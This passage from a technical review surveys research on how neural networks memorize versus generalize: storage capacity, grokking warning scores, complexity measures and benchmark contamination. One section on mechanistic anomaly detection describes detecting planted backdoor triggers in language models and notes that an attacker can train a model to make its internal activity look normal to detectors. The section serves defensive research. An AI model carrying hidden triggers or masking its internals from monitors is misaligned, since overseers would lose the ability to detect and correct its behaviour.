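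The remaining candidate is simplicity. Rings and path-stars have about as many edges as nodes, so a lookup table and a set of embeddings take similar space. In the six-node ring, scoring a neighbor 1 above the best other node takes a weight norm of 3.5 for the lookup matrix and 2.4 for the circle. In a 15-node ring, the same margin takes a norm of 5.5 for the lookup matrix and 7.8 for the circle, because nodes packed more tightly on the circle are harder to tell apart. Weight decay therefore does not consistently favor the geometry.

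Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They trained a simpler network made only of embeddings, which cannot use a separate lookup matrix. Even with 100 dimensions, far more than the small graphs required, its embeddings converged to a few leading eigenvectors. This shows that training on edges alone can produce a global arrangement, but not why a model learns this arrangement when it could use a lookup table instead. They suggest that a subtler measure of simplicity, such as flatness, might explain this, but leave the question open.

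### The same facts with and without geometry

The geometry also depends on the training settings. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks on a 15-node ring and tested whether the embeddings could identify each node's neighbors without the lookup part of the middle layer. A positive margin means they can. With small starting embeddings and a learning rate of 0.01, the margin was 7.87. With large starting embeddings and a learning rate of 0.0001, it was −0.75, and the embeddings stayed nearly at right angles to one another. Small starting embeddings still produced a weak geometry at that low learning rate, so the starting size of the embeddings can determine whether memorized facts look orderly.

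*When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) uses transformers trained on artificial graphs to examine whether memorizing a graph necessarily produces a geometry. In its main experiments, the graphs had 60 nodes and the embeddings had 128 dimensions. The paper counts a network as geometric only if distances between embeddings reflect distances in the graph. This test could miss the zigzag arrangements that Noroozizadeh and colleagues sometimes found, which look messy but still encode the graph. In these arrangements, neighbors lie far apart and nodes two steps apart lie close together.

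Shared attributes can also give memorized facts a structure. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a network in which each subject's embedding combines vectors for all its attributes. Two people born in the same city would have similar embeddings, and a later layer would pick out the requested attribute. The required dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects, so it roughly doubles when the number of people rises from a thousand to a million.

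### Memorizing edges, generalizing to paths

The edges of a path-star graph count as memorized under the definitions introduced earlier. A network has little basis for predicting an edge that is missing from its training set, so each edge would have a high leave-one-out score. A general model of path-star graphs could not predict which label belongs where, so this information also counts as unintended memorization. The unseen paths, however, have low leave-one-out scores, because the network predicts them correctly without training on them.

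The network therefore memorizes the edges and generalizes to the paths, using the same embeddings for both. Orderly embeddings are good evidence that a network can answer new questions about its facts, but not that it derived those facts from a rule. Sharing embeddings in this way may also make individual facts hard to edit or remove, and closeness between embeddings could suggest links that don't exist.

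This evidence comes from artificial graphs and fairly small networks. It is unclear how far the result applies to language models, because they learn about entities from varied sentences and the entities' names often span several tokens.

### How much a language model can store

Morris and colleagues measure how much a model stores, regardless of its geometry. For a given text, they compare the probability p under the trained model with the probability q under a reference model:

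memorized bits = log₂(max(p, q) / q)

If q is 2⁻²⁰⁰ and p is 2⁻⁵⁰, the model has memorized 150 bits of the text. A model's capacity is the total number of bits it has memorized once training on larger sets of random sequences stops raising that total. A model with 6.9 million weights leveled off at about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 of the 64-token sequences used in training. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per weight raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

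Capacity also predicted where double descent occurs. On ordinary text, test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell once the information exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot store each text separately has to share information between texts, and that this sharing leads to generalization.

By this estimate, a model with 8 billion weights can store about 3.6 gigabytes. One recent model of that size was trained on about 7,000 gigabytes of text, so it could have memorized only a small part of it. In the experiments with large training sets and no duplicates, models completed training passages only slightly more often than unseen ones, which suggests that the successful completions came from generalization.

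Capacity in bits is a property of the model, although the number of bits counted for a particular text also depends on the text and the reference model. An associative memory and a geometric one could hold the same number of bits, so capacity is not a geometric signature.

Memorizing random data can teach a network something general. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes models that memorized one set of sequences with no statistical structure, then memorized a second set faster. Larger models also memorized faster. Since the sequences contain no pattern to learn, these speeds reflect properties of the model.

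### Global structure that forms early and breaks down

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, by Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, disputes the idea that models memorize until they run out of capacity and only then generalize. The researchers trained small transformers on invented languages. In one language, 250 words belong to five classes, and class M words always come before class N words, as class P words do before class Q words. Each pair of words occurs only once, so the network has to use the classes to predict unseen pairs.

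The researchers then gave the network artificial embeddings from the line between the average M embedding and the average P embedding. Early in training, the network predicted N words for points near the M end and Q words for points near the P end, and its predictions changed smoothly in between. In the largest network, this pattern was present by step 300, had weakened by step 76,000 and later disappeared. By then, the network no longer predicted N words even for the average M embedding, although it usually still did for real M words.

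A second language made memorization measurable in bits. It has 100,000 possible five-word cores, and the networks trained on sentences built from half of them. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which cores were in its training set, needs 20.93 bits per sentence. A network that needs fewer bits than this baseline for training sentences must have memorized something about them. At first, the number of bits fell toward the baseline for both training and unseen sentences. Later, the two larger networks went below it on training sentences and above it on unseen ones, and this effect was strongest in the largest network. The smallest network stayed near the baseline.

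Morris and colleagues' capacity estimate of 3.6 bits per weight fits these results well. Recording which half of the cores were in the training set takes about 100,000 bits. Judging by their dimensions, the three networks have roughly 2,000, 28,000 and 200,000 weights. By this estimate they can store about 7,000, 100,000 and 700,000 bits, so only the largest had ample room to memorize the cores.

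The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because Morris and colleagues mainly vary the amount of data, while Wang and colleagues follow networks through training on fixed data. A network can learn the grammar first and then use its spare capacity to memorize. In the first language, the structure had weakened by the time the network had made about 600 passes through the training set. Large language models usually see most of their text far fewer times, so they may never reach this stage. Both experiments measure the model and use the known grammar as a standard for comparison.

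### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) identified separate circuits for memorizing and generalizing. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains. Each chain is a table of the probabilities that each of ten symbols will follow the current one. A network can generalize to any chain by counting which symbols followed the current one earlier in the prompt. It can also memorize the K tables, work out which one produced the prompt, and use it to predict the next symbol.

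The researchers identified four phases, although any one network went through at most three of them. In each phase, a network either memorized or generalized, and used either the frequencies of single symbols or those of neighboring pairs. With pairs, the generalizing circuit is an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and retrieves what came next. The memorizing circuit instead averages information about all neighboring pairs into one "task vector":

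φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the symbol at position i, and λ turns each pair into a vector. A later layer combines φ with the current symbol to predict the next one. Replacing the task vector of one sequence with that of a sequence from another chain made the network predict according to the other chain.

In a network trained on 64 chains, the task vectors began as diffuse clouds and later formed well-separated clusters, one for each chain. The information they carried about which chain was in use rose toward the maximum of log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The separate clusters were therefore a sign of memorization here. The network could still handle new sequences from its training chains, but not new chains.

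The circuit a network ended up with depended on the number of chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, networks memorized without forming an induction head. Between 94 and about 7,000, they generalized first and memorized later, as Carroll and colleagues' transformers did with linear rules. Above that, they kept generalizing.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to how quickly the circuits form relative to each other. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled this threshold, and giving the network the identity of the chain in use raised it tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the memorizing circuit can encode, although a second method of estimating it gave 5,000. All these measurements were made on the model and required knowing the best possible prediction for each strategy.

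### Memorized passages of ordinary text

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looked for traces of specific passages in language models trained on ordinary text. It trained classifiers to detect memorization from a model's hidden vectors, then tested them on sequences left out of the classifiers' training. A control for differences unrelated to memorization reached an accuracy of about 0.7 in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in those of Mistral-7B. The classifiers still beat the controls by an average of 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.30 in Mistral-7B, and 0.35 in the much smaller Pythia-70M. These results are fairly good evidence that memorized passages share a recognizable geometry.

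*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) traced how memorized sequences affected the weights of Pythia models during training. The lower layers were the most involved in both memorizing and forgetting, whereas memorization was concentrated in the later layers of the image classifiers that Stephenson and colleagues studied. Eichin and colleagues' method also measures the model, but it needs access to the training process.

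Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, asked instead which texts are easy to memorize. The study used 1,000 passages of 150 tokens each from the training data of the GPT-Neo models. A passage counted as memorized if a model, given its beginning, completed it word for word. To estimate a passage's intrinsic dimension, Arnold treated its tokens as a cloud of points and applied TwoNN. The estimate was 2.08 for a passage from a website's privacy policy and 9.07 for a description of a lakeside town.

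| Copies in the training data | Passages with higher intrinsic dimension |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 10 | memorized less often by models of all sizes |
| 10 to 100 | memorized somewhat less often by large models, slightly more often by small ones |
| 100 to 1,000 | memorized about as often as others |

The embeddings came from BERT, a separate language model, so the dimension describes the text as BERT represents it. The dimension would be the same if GPT-Neo had never trained on the passage. The memorization rate Arnold measured does depend on GPT-Neo, so the study relates a property of the text to that model's behavior.

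The reason for the relation is also uncertain. Arnold controlled for exact copies but not for near-copies, which are common in boilerplate such as privacy policies. A model may also complete a formulaic passage correctly because its wording is predictable, and for this reason Morris and colleagues object to treating reproduction as proof of memorization.

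## Whether a signature can serve as a diagnostic

Using a geometric signature as a diagnostic means taking a measurement from a trained network and inferring how the network solves its task. This inference depends on five premises, each with evidence for and against it.

1. Memorizing and generalizing solutions differ in geometry. In the toy model of Henighan and colleagues, a memorizing network arranges its training examples in a polygon and a generalizing one arranges features that way. But networks can also store arbitrary facts in an orderly global arrangement, and classifiers trained on random labels can show the same neural collapse as those trained on true ones.
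2. The difference survives outside toy tasks. Spiky activations identified most known copies in Stable Diffusion. On the MNIST digits, however, D* ranked the images in nearly the same order before training as after it.
3. One can measure the difference without knowing the right features. Merullo and colleagues suppressed most memorized passages in a language model by deleting low-curvature directions, and the deletion needed no list of the passages. Sivasankar's measure of synchronization, by contrast, could miss the structure when the inputs were in the wrong order.
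4. The reading is stable across layers, training time and data. Correlation traps marked the loss of generalization in both of Prakash and Martin's tasks. Effective rank is much less stable, since it can keep falling long after grokking, as Truong found.
5. The reading adds something to a held-out test. The critical scale of López Amado and colleagues flagged most of the rare digits that never appeared in an image generator's samples. Manifold dimension, by contrast, requires labeled test images, which already give the test error.

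No signature has strong evidence for all five premises, and how much a gap matters depends on the use. A signature can forecast grokking without showing which examples a network has stored, but it can explain a single answer only if every premise holds for that answer.

### Predicting test error without test data

A signature that predicts test error from a trained network and its training set would make held-out data unnecessary. Researchers call such a signature a complexity measure. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) defines it as any measurement of a network's structure that describes its ability to generalize, where a lower value should ideally mean a smaller generalization gap.

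Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) published the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They computed about 40 complexity measures on more than 10,000 image classifiers, which differed in seven training settings such as depth, width and learning rate. They then used a rank correlation to check whether each measure ranked the networks in the same order as their generalization gaps.

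A high correlation can be misleading. In this collection, a measure that depends only on a network's number of layers would have a correlation of 0.362, because depth affects generalization, but it could only guess between two networks of equal depth. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. The layer-counting measure gets 0.11 on this stricter score.

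Many measures based on weight norms correlated negatively with the generalization gap, so the networks they rated as simpler tended to generalize worse. Measures of sharpness did best, but *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* did not find the same success in modern settings. Jiang and colleagues also warned against testing measures on networks trained with different shares of random labels, because these may not represent ordinary networks. Loftus's results support this warning, since the tail index predicted accuracy well only when the share of wrong labels varied.

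*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) argued that an average can hide complete failures. It compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments and scored each measure by its worst result across changes in the training settings. Each measure had at least one kind of change for which it was always wrong about whether generalization improved or worsened. Most measures handled changes in training set size well, but all of them had trouble with changes in width and depth. Norm-based measures did best when only the learning rate changed.

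Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain how a measure can work in one setting and fail in another. A standard bound on the classifier's error grows in proportion to its weight norm. Doubling every weight after training doubles the bound but changes no predictions. The norm can still be informative if nobody alters it after training, because it reflects how easily the training procedure separated the data.

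A public competition in 2020 made it harder to tune a measure to the networks used for testing (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, 2020). Contestants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned a single number. The organizers ran the code on networks the contestants had never seen, including classifiers of flowers, pets and clothing. All the networks fitted their training sets almost perfectly, so training accuracy could not be used to tell which ones generalized better. The organizers scored each submission by how much it helped predict which of two networks generalized better, beyond what could be predicted from their training settings. At least one entry, *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), relied on hidden vectors.

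By these standards, the evidence from 2026 is weaker than its correlations suggest. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* covers 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families. With only the number of weights held constant, the correlation between accuracy and effective dimension at the output was 0.75 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.67 on ImageNet. With the same control, the correlation between accuracy and depth was 0.61 on ImageNet, so the number of layers predicted accuracy there nearly as well as the geometry did. The study did not compare networks that differed in only one training setting.

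The paper's evidence for a causal link is also weak. Adding noise to the hidden vectors raised their effective dimension and lowered accuracy, but across the 52 classifiers, those with a higher dimension tended to be more accurate. Noise can also cause errors for reasons unrelated to dimension. It raised the dimension by 219 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in a ResNet-18, while in a DenseNet-121 it raised the dimension by 666 and lowered accuracy by 75.7 points.

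For 15 GPT-type language models, the paper reports a correlation of 0.69 between "compression" and the quality of the representation. But compression is calculated using the output dimension, which is also the measure of quality, so the two would tend to correlate whatever the models had learned. The study also did not measure the models' accuracy.

The measurements used 2,000 evaluation images. With labels, the same number of images would be enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about two percentage points. For ordinary model selection, a small labeled test set therefore takes less effort and is far more reliable. A complexity measure could be useful when images are available but labels are not, or when every example has to go into training.

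### Forecasting grokking

A forecast of grokking has to come early enough to be useful, and it must not predict grokking in runs that never generalize. Several recent warning scores give enough notice, but few papers properly test them for false alarms.

Golwala compares the distance between classes with the spread within them, using hidden vectors from the layer before the output:

ILDR = (mean squared distance between class centers) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own class center)

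The name stands for inter/intra-class distance ratio. The alarm goes off when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold using one separate run and then kept it fixed. In eight runs on modular multiplication, the alarm came an average of 950 steps before grokking, with a standard deviation of 250. In one run each, it came 2,900 steps before grokking on modular division and 14,800 steps before on composing permutations of five objects. On the permutation task, the weight norm gave almost as much warning.

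With more training data, the alarm no longer came before grokking. It came 500 steps after grokking when the network trained on 40% of the table, and at the same step as grokking when it trained on 50%. Golwala suggests that with plenty of data the hidden vectors reorganize and the network generalizes almost simultaneously. The rule itself may also be responsible, because it takes its baseline at step 3,000. These networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so an early warning was almost impossible.

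ILDR also requires labeled held-out examples, which can already be used to compute the test loss. Golwala compared ILDR with the weight norm and a gradient-based signal, but not with the test loss, so it is unclear how much warning the geometry adds beyond that loss. The alarm is also a poor guide to when training can stop. In five runs, held-out accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7.1% to 99.3%.

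Xu uses the curvature of the loss instead. The method takes one training step on each of two batches of examples, in both orders, and measures how far apart the resulting weights are. This gap, called the commutator defect, is larger where the loss surface curves more, so it indicates curvature without requiring the Hessian. In all 12 runs that grokked at the standard learning rate, the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. With a much lower learning rate, it rose within the first 5% of the time the network took to grok.

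The defect also rose to 30–50 times its starting level on two operations that the networks never learned to generalize. In networks that grokked, it eventually reached at least 500 times its starting level, so the two groups are easy to tell apart afterward, but their curves overlap at the time of the alarm. Artificially boosting the defect also did not make networks grok sooner.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, use a diagnostic that needs no held-out data, and they report its false alarms. They recorded the probability a transformer gave to the right answer on each of 100 training sums. They fitted a simple linear rule to how the distribution of these probabilities changed over a stretch of training. A large error in the fit suggests the network's outputs are reorganizing. The diagnostic raises an alarm when this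 error stays above ten times its baseline for two successive stretches.

| Warning score | Lead over generalization | Runs that never generalize | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ILDR, Golwala | 950 steps on average, 8 runs | no false-alarm rate | modular arithmetic, rearrangements |
| Commutator defect, Xu | 600–1,600 steps, 12 runs | also rises | modular arithmetic |
| Entropy of activations, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* | 1,020 steps on average, 10 runs | also falls in networks without attention | modular arithmetic, rearrangements |
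| Error of the linear fit, Wang and colleagues | median of 1,068 steps, 4 of 5 runs | alarms in 6 of 12 | mainly modular arithmetic |

The lead times are not directly comparable, because the papers count a network as generalizing at accuracies from 90% to 99%. The range of tasks is also narrow. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* tests the commutator defect on nested brackets and on translating commands into actions, but these are still small, artificial tasks with exact rules. In both, the defect again rose before accuracy did at every learning rate tested.

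In the test by Wang and colleagues, six of the ten alarms were false. The lead time was also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps, and on another set of random seeds the same rule missed every run that grokked. Their comparison with the weight norm shows why one should not judge a forecast from complete runs. The highest norm reached during a run separated grokking from non-grokking runs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98), but an alarm based on the norm, with its threshold fixed on other runs, never went off in the test runs.

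*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested warning scores on 466 runs, some with interventions that changed the time of grokking up to about 100-fold. On MNIST, the score that best avoided false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps in ordinary runs. It failed when the interventions changed the usual relation between the weight norm and generalization, because it relied on the norm to recognize false alarms. On arithmetic tasks, no score could keep false alarms below 5%. Some of those networks had formed the right structure but could not generalize, and they showed stronger signs of progress than networks that were about to succeed.

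These scores help researchers decide when to save extra copies of a small network that they expect to grok, but the scores do not yet show whether an unfamiliar run will generalize.

### Flagging single memorized examples

Signatures have worked best at identifying individual images that image generators have memorized. A researcher who has the training data can search it for the original of each flagged image, so even a detector with many false alarms can produce a useful shortlist.

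Checking whether a network has stored a particular example is much harder for classifiers, because they output only a label, so the network has to be retrained without the example. The available measures don't reduce this work much. D* mostly picks out unusual images, and in Dorseuil and colleagues' experiments, leverage did not always improve on the network's error alone. These measures might still help choose which examples to leave out when retraining, but they are not good evidence that the network has stored a particular one.

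### Identifying how a model reached an answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect when a model produces an answer for an unusual reason, even if the answer looks normal. It compares the model's internal processing on a new input with its processing on trusted inputs, without requiring a full explanation of either. Olah suggested that D* could be one such method, since a network that has memorized an example may handle it as a special case.

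*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tests a simple detector of this kind. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the model's internal activations on trusted examples and flags new examples by their Mahalanobis distance, which also underlies D*. The models answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty shortcut when it mentions Bob. The detector is fitted only on easy Alice questions and must then distinguish hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones.

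Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors in this setup were partly recognizing the names Alice and Bob. They replaced each with 16 names and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted examples. Detection became harder on most tasks. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked on every model and task. A detector that appears to recognize a change in how a model reasons can therefore be responding to a difference in the prompts.

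Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid hidden vectors, because an attacker can train a model to make its internal activity look normal. Their method has three steps:

1. Make many small random changes to the trained weights, staying close to the original model.
2. After each change, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, using the model's own original answer as the correct one for the new input.
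3. Calculate how closely the losses rise and fall together.

If two inputs rely on the same weights, a change to those weights that worsens performance on one should also worsen it on the other. A low correlation with all the trusted examples suggests that the model handled the new input differently. Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training that make a model give an answer the attacker chose. In image classifiers, the method scored 0.93 on a standard measure of defense, and the next best method scored 0.83. In language models, its AUROC was above 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor.

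Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must not disturb normal behavior, so it has to use directions in which the loss on trusted data is nearly flat. Merullo and colleagues expect memorized content in low-curvature directions for a similar reason. Keenan and colleagues mention detecting memorization as another possible use, but the experiments described here tested planted triggers and unusual or manipulated images. The method also flagged ordinary images from outside the training distribution. That is desirable in a general alarm, but it creates the same ambiguity as D*, because an input can be unusual without the model having memorized it.

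Olah warned that superposition could make such cases harder to find. For example, in a perfect polygon of 1,000 examples in two dimensions, every answer is a special case, but each example has a D* of only 0.002, so none stands out. A network could likewise spread a rare mechanism across directions that it also uses for ordinary features. Comparing losses instead of hidden vectors may help, but only if the rare mechanism and the ordinary ones depend on different enough weights.

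The choice of trusted examples also matters. If the model answers them from memory, the detector will treat recall as normal and could flag an answer the model has worked out. Mechanistic anomaly detection can show that a model processes two groups of inputs differently, but identifying which group it has memorized requires separate evidence.

### Benchmark contamination

The usual way to get that evidence is a held-out test, which fails under benchmark contamination, when test questions or close copies of them are in the training data. Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked. A model that recalls the answers to all 300 and can solve 60% of the others will score 72%, although it would score only about 60% on new questions. Splitting the data more carefully into training and test sets does not help if the leaked copies came from elsewhere on the internet.

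A signature that separated recalled answers from worked-out ones would be a valuable diagnostic. Detecting that a question was in the training data would not be enough, since a model may still work out the answer. The signature would also have to handle answers that combine recall with calculation.

The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues shows why it is difficult to use a signature as a diagnostic. One could delete a model's low-curvature directions and assume it had memorized the answer to any question it then gets wrong. But the edit also weakened the model's arithmetic, so this test could classify an answer as memorized when the model had calculated it.

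Testing a model on new questions of the same difficulty is simpler than looking for a signature. If the model does much worse on them than on the published questions, contamination is a likely cause. For arithmetic problems, changing the numbers may be enough to make new ones. A signature would be most useful where good new questions are scarce, as with problems that take experts days to write, or where one needs to know which answers a model recalled.

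### What a fair test would require

A fair test needs models whose mixture of memorized and learned content is known in advance. A simple version would train models on modular addition. Most of the training sums would have the right answer, some would have a random wrong answer, and a few numbers would appear much less often than the rest.

| Training item | Has to be memorized | Flagged by input rarity | Flagged by a good signature |
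| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common numbers, right answer | no | no | no |
| Rare number, right answer | no | yes | no |
| Common numbers, wrong answer | yes | no | yes |
| Rare number, wrong answer | yes | yes | yes |

The two middle rows separate storage from rarity. A network might still memorize a sum with a rare number even though the rule would give the same answer. One could check this by leaving each item out of the training data for half the networks and testing whether those networks get it right. The test should also include repeated items, since duplicates have made both D* and leave-one-out scores misleading.

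To test a signature as a diagnostic, researchers would choose the layer, training step and threshold on one group of networks, then apply them unchanged to networks with new seeds, widths and tasks. They would also compare the signature with input rarity and with the loss on each item during training. The loss is a strong baseline because networks tend to fit wrong labels later than right ones, and a geometric measure that only matched it would add little. The test should use a realistic share of memorized items so that the false alarms reflect ordinary use.

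Howe uses a design close to this one, but for a different question. The study forecasts when small language models learn to copy a passage from earlier in their input, which requires an induction head. Its warning signal is an earlier component that attends to the previous word. Howe trained 30 transformers that could learn to copy and 15 that could not, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer.

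In the 30 networks, the signal came a median of 975 steps before copying, about 15% of the training time to that point. It predicted the order in which the networks would learn with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Evaluating the signal therefore requires comparing both its accuracy and its lead time with those of a baseline.

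Howe then applied the rule to new networks without changing it. Copying appeared within the predicted interval in all ten networks of a wider design and in nine of ten trained on a different artificial language, with no false alarms. Howe also designed a language to break the rule by making attention to the previous word useful even without copying. On this language, the signal gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn to copy. The original test had not exposed this problem because it included no such case. Combining the signal with early signs of copying in the model's behavior removed the false alarms.

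This experiment shows that an internal signal can give earlier warning of a new ability than the loss does, but it doesn't test whether such a signal can identify memorized answers. The experiment also used a component that researchers already knew forms before induction heads, and most abilities have no such known precursor.

Other experiments include parts of the missing test for memorization. For example, Loftus calibrates on known label noise, and López Amado and colleagues compare generators trained with and without duplicates. Neither study combines items of known type, fixed thresholds and both simple baselines.

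Researchers have enough computing power to validate a signature on small models, since Howe trained 118 of them on a single consumer graphics card. But a developer normally trains only one of each of the largest models and has no copy trained without a given example, so researchers would have to validate a signature on smaller models and then show that it still works at the larger size.
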